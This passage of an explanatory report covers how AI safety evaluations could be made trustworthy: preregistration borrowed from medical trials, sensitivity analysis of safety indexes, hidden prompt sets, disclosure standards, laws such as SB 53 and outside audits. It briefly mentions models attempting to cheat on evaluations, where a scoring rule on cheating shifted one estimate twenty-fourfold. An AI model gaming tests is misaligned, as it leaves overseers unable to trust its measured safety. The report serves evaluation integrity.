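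| Whether to train on the test | Hidden or renewed prompts | Whether the hidden prompts are any good |
| How much to explain about each test | Reporting standards and laws | Tests that the report never mentions |
| Who checks the results | Outside audits | Who pays and who grants access |

Registration has the longest record, because medicine has used it for more than 20 years.

### Naming the outcome before the trial

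Researchers register a drug trial by entering their plan in a public database before they recruit patients. The plan names a primary outcome, the one result they will use to judge whether the drug worked. Two large registers opened in 2000, and in 2005 a committee of leading medical editors made advance registration a condition of publication.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.

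| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 registered trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the earlier 57%.

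Some of those other benefits may be real, but many arise by chance. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial on any one outcome, it has a 26% chance (1 − 0.975^12) of looking beneficial on at least one of twelve independent outcomes.

The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin point out that standard heart treatment had improved, which makes a new drug's benefit harder to detect, and that the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. They ruled out stronger comparison treatments as an explanation, since about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo.

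The outcomes measured also changed, but this explains little of the fall in the share of trials showing a benefit. Many of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or artery width, while most later ones counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks, which are harder to influence. Among trials that counted these events, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years avoids confusing the effect of registration with changes over time, but the results conflict. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found no such difference for new cancer drugs. One possible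 reason is that companies were quick to register trials they expected to go well. When registration is voluntary, the researchers who register are a self-selected group, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

### Registered outcomes still change

Registration also fails if researchers register one outcome and report another. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combines 70 articles that checked for this in more than 6,000 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimates that 29% to 37% of studies have at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome. This range includes changes that researchers openly declared, so it overstates misconduct. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 registered trials of treatments for stomach, bowel and liver disease, most often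 because researchers had measured the outcome at a different time.

Changing a trial's primary outcome may also inflate its reported results. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) found such changes in 130 of 389 trials, and those 130 reported effects about 16% larger on average than the others. Excluding trials with more than two groups of patients reduced the difference to about 4%, which could have been due to chance.

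For *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They found undeclared discrepancies in 58. That number is high partly because even one unreported minor outcome counted as a discrepancy, and the trial researchers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two of the five journals rejected every one.

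All five journals had endorsed a reporting guideline that allows researchers to change outcomes if they disclose the change, but the editors evidently did not enforce it. Checking each trial took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours. In a later experiment, peer reviewers received registration details, but this had no detectable effect on discrepancies. Registration makes it possible to detect switched outcomes, but someone still needs the time to check and the power to insist on a correction.

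### What would a register of AI tests contain?

The most detailed proposal is *PREP-Eval*, a six-phase protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. In the first three phases, evaluators write down why they are testing, what would count as success, which methods they will use and how they will analyse the results. They then file this plan in a time-stamped repository, publicly or with a trusted third party. After the tests, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan. Evaluators may still change their minds or explore unexpected findings, but readers can see which results were planned.

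*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that, before anyone decides whether to release the model, evaluators also register the categories of harm, the smallest failure rate the test must be able to detect, how they will sample prompts, and which results would lead to which decision.

To prevent the problems that arise with safety scores, a plan would have to fix some further details:

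- how many versions of the model the developer will test, and how it will choose between them
- which judge will grade the answers
- how to score refusals to grade, crashed runs and attempts at cheating
- which results the developer will publish however they turn out

The rule on cheating alone moved METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 24.

Few evaluators preregister their evaluations. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), itself a preregistered study, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected public information on 635 benchmarks and found no links to preregistrations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their own project added the field for the link, and few benchmark developers would have had a reason to supply one. However, the UK AI Security Institute has said that it preregisters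 evaluations, according to Carro and colleagues.

Running a benchmark can take an afternoon, while a drug trial takes years, so a developer could run the benchmark first, look at the scores and then register the plan that suits them. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes registering a plan to test a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody outside the model's developer can see the results first. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their full protocol on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify. Six qualifying models came out later. The first, Grok 4.20, served as the confirmatory test and the other five as follow-ups.

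Developers can test their own models before they register a plan, so they would need a different safeguard, such as prompts that an outside body releases only after registration.

When a plan contains details that would help an attacker, evaluators can keep it private and publish its hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. If they later release the plan or show it to a regulator, anyone who sees it can check that it matches the hash. A Manifund fundraising page for a tool of this kind says that adoption is close to zero. A hash proves that a plan existed by the time the hash was published, but not that it was the only plan. A developer could post hashes of 20 plans and reveal only the one that fits its results, so the register would have to show how many plans each developer had filed for each model.

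### Sensitivity analysis, step by step

Registering one formula for an index stops the publisher from choosing between formulas after seeing the scores, but the registered formula may still be an odd one. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the choice of formula affects the models' ranks. The publisher lists the reasonable options for each decision behind the index, recalculates the index for every combination and publishes the range of ranks that each model receives.

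Here is an invented example with four models, where higher scores are safer and Model J has no jailbreak result.

| | Refusals | Jailbreaks | Honesty | Range of ranks | Times ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model G | 90 | 85 | 60 | 1 to 4 | 11 of 18 |
| Model H | 80 | 78 | 76 | 1 to 3 | 3 of 18 |
| Model J | 70 | none | 88 | 1 to 3 | 4 of 18 |
| Model K | 65 | 70 | 68 | 3 to 4 | 0 of 18 |

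Sixteen of the 18 versions are averages, one for each combination of three choices (4 × 2 × 2). The publisher can weight the three tests equally or count one of them double, which gives four sets of weights. It can use the raw scores or rescale each test from the worst model to the best. It can leave Model J's missing score out of the average or replace it with the lowest score of any other model. The other two versions rank each model by its lowest raw score, once for each way of handling the missing score.

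A dashboard that ranked models by the plain average of their available scores would put Model J first with 79, ahead of G with 78.3 and H with 78. The analysis shows that J easily loses this lead under other scoring choices. It also shows that the weight given to honesty matters most, since G comes third whenever honesty counts double. A publisher can then tell readers that G is the best choice unless they care a great deal about honesty, which is more useful than any one of the 18 rankings.

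G wins in 11 of the 18 versions of the analysis, but this does not mean it has a 61% chance of being the safest model. Adding more versions that favour honesty would lower G's share of wins, so a publisher can manipulate the result by choosing which versions to include. Registering the list of versions in advance would help prevent this.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* uses this method to study how the software around a model affects its measured safety. The main analysis has 18 versions, which differ in the benchmarks and models they include and in how they treat answers that the scoring program can't read. A separate exploratory analysis has 384 versions. The paper reports that the scoring method alone could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it.

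### Intervals, hidden prompts and new editions

Publishing the separate scores takes almost no effort and lets readers do such an analysis themselves. Readers could spot the doubtful zero in Gemini 3.1 Pro's HELM Safety results only because the Future of Life Institute had listed the component scores. Each score also needs its sample size and a margin of error. If a 2% unsafe rate comes from 4 failures in 200 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. If a developer picks the best of ten checkpoints, the usual interval will be built around an unsafe rate that is too low.

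Hidden prompts address a different problem, which is that developers can train on published prompts. Reynolds cites researchers who replaced public questions with an independently built hidden set and found that models' public scores had overstated their performance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep such sets and control access to them.

Outsiders can't check hidden prompts for mistakes or for a narrow choice of subjects, so they have to trust the organization that keeps them. The prompts also don't stay fully hidden, because evaluators usually test a closed model by sending prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. An evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to keep the prompts, or can replace some of them regularly.

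Replacing prompts makes it harder to follow progress over time, but running an older model on the new edition helps. Suppose Model P scored 80 on last year's edition and the newer Model Q scores 76 on this year's. If P scores 70 on this year's edition, then Q is 6 points better than P, and its score is below P's old 80 because the new prompts are harder, not because safety has declined. However, P's developer may have trained on the old prompts, which would explain part of P's 10-point drop. Running several models from different developers on both editions would be more reliable.

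Publishers of expert scorecards can also calculate a second score from only the indicators that appear in both editions. This doesn't work if too few indicators carry over, as in the Transparency Index, which kept only nine of its 100 unchanged in 2025. Publishers also need to decide when a test is no longer useful. Li and colleagues note that benchmarks lack the version numbers and warnings about outdated releases that software has, and that researchers keep citing benchmarks long after conditions have changed.

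### Standards for describing a test

Several bodies have written guidance on what evaluators should disclose. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. According to Manifund, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. It also separates evaluations that suit automated benchmarks from those that need other methods, according to a comment from Princeton University. The comment argues for measuring an agent's reliability, including the severity of its failures, separately from its ability.

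*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for the part of a system card that covers chemical and biological dangers. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard asks AI developers to explain what they tested, how they tested it and how the results affected their decisions. Some criteria accept a general statement about a group of tests instead of details on each one, which saves work but can hide exceptions.

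Government institutes are also developing common advice through an international network for AI measurement. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust their results. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) covers earlier steps, starting with deciding what an evaluation is for and which tests suit that purpose.

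None of this guidance binds developers, and current practice falls far short of it. Reuel and colleagues checked about 100,000 published results for the information needed to repeat a test, such as the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At least one basic piece of this information was missing from 96.5% of the results. In 180 cases, the developer and an outsider had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic information, and the outsiders' included 16.6% of it on average.

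The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for, the equivalent of three items out of 28. This figure probably understates how well developers document their benchmarks. The researchers drew most of the background information from automatically generated summaries, which existed for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so a benchmark with a thorough paper but no summary would score badly.

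Better descriptions of evaluation settings matter because published results often disagree. Several organisations published scores for the same model on the same measurement in 181 cases, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Chance explains some of these gaps, but without the settings, readers can't tell chance from a difference in method or a favourable choice of run.

A developer can meet a standard for describing tests by describing five of them perfectly and never mentioning a sixth. Only a rule about which results must be reported can prevent that omission.

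### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. In the report, the developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require results from any particular test. It also defines a catastrophe as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a developer can leave out its results on bias or self-harm.

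SB 53 creates a weak form of registration. A developer must publish its framework and follow it, so if it promises a particular test there, readers can notice when the result is missing. A developer can avoid this scrutiny by writing a vague framework. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This ban might cover a summary that leaves out the worst result.

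New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators revised it to follow California's law closely, and it also lets developers choose which tests to run.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further, although signing it is voluntary. It requires signatories to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks, as Carro and colleagues note. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They send the EU's AI Office a detailed report that includes at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at random, which prevents developers from showing only their best answers. The public may get only a summary, so the Code does more to stop developers from misleading regulators than from misleading dashboard readers.

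These rules also miss many of the smaller open models that people download and build on. Chae and colleagues point out that the EU duties apply mainly to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the Californian duties mainly to models trained with more than 10^26.

Legislators could instead list the benchmarks that every developer must report. Buyers could then compare models, but developers would train for the listed tests, as Goodhart's law predicts, and a list written into law would soon be out of date. A more workable law would set the risk categories and let an independent body choose the tests each year. That body would keep some prompts secret, so that developers would know which risks the tests cover but not all the questions.

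Full disclosure can help attackers, so SB 53 lets developers remove dangerous details if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. This is a sensible compromise because it leaves a record that a court or regulator can check. Until one does, though, readers have little protection against a developer that removes embarrassing results and cites security as the reason.

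### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could see unpublished tests, count the checkpoints, find abandoned runs and compare the system card with the original plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that independent evaluators should judge whether a developer's tests can support its claims, including whether the tests are large enough and cover enough kinds of harm. It also argues that existing programmes, including those of METR and the UK AI Security Institute, do more to check whether results hold up in new settings than whether samples are large enough.

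In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments are voluntary. Their effect on selective reporting will depend partly on whether the evaluators can see every run and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. OpenAI's outside testers now need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests.

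A company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one the next year, and evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to share its views. Regulators could reduce the first problem by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers. They would also have to find enough qualified people, and METR already lacked the capacity to evaluate GPT-5.5 before its release.
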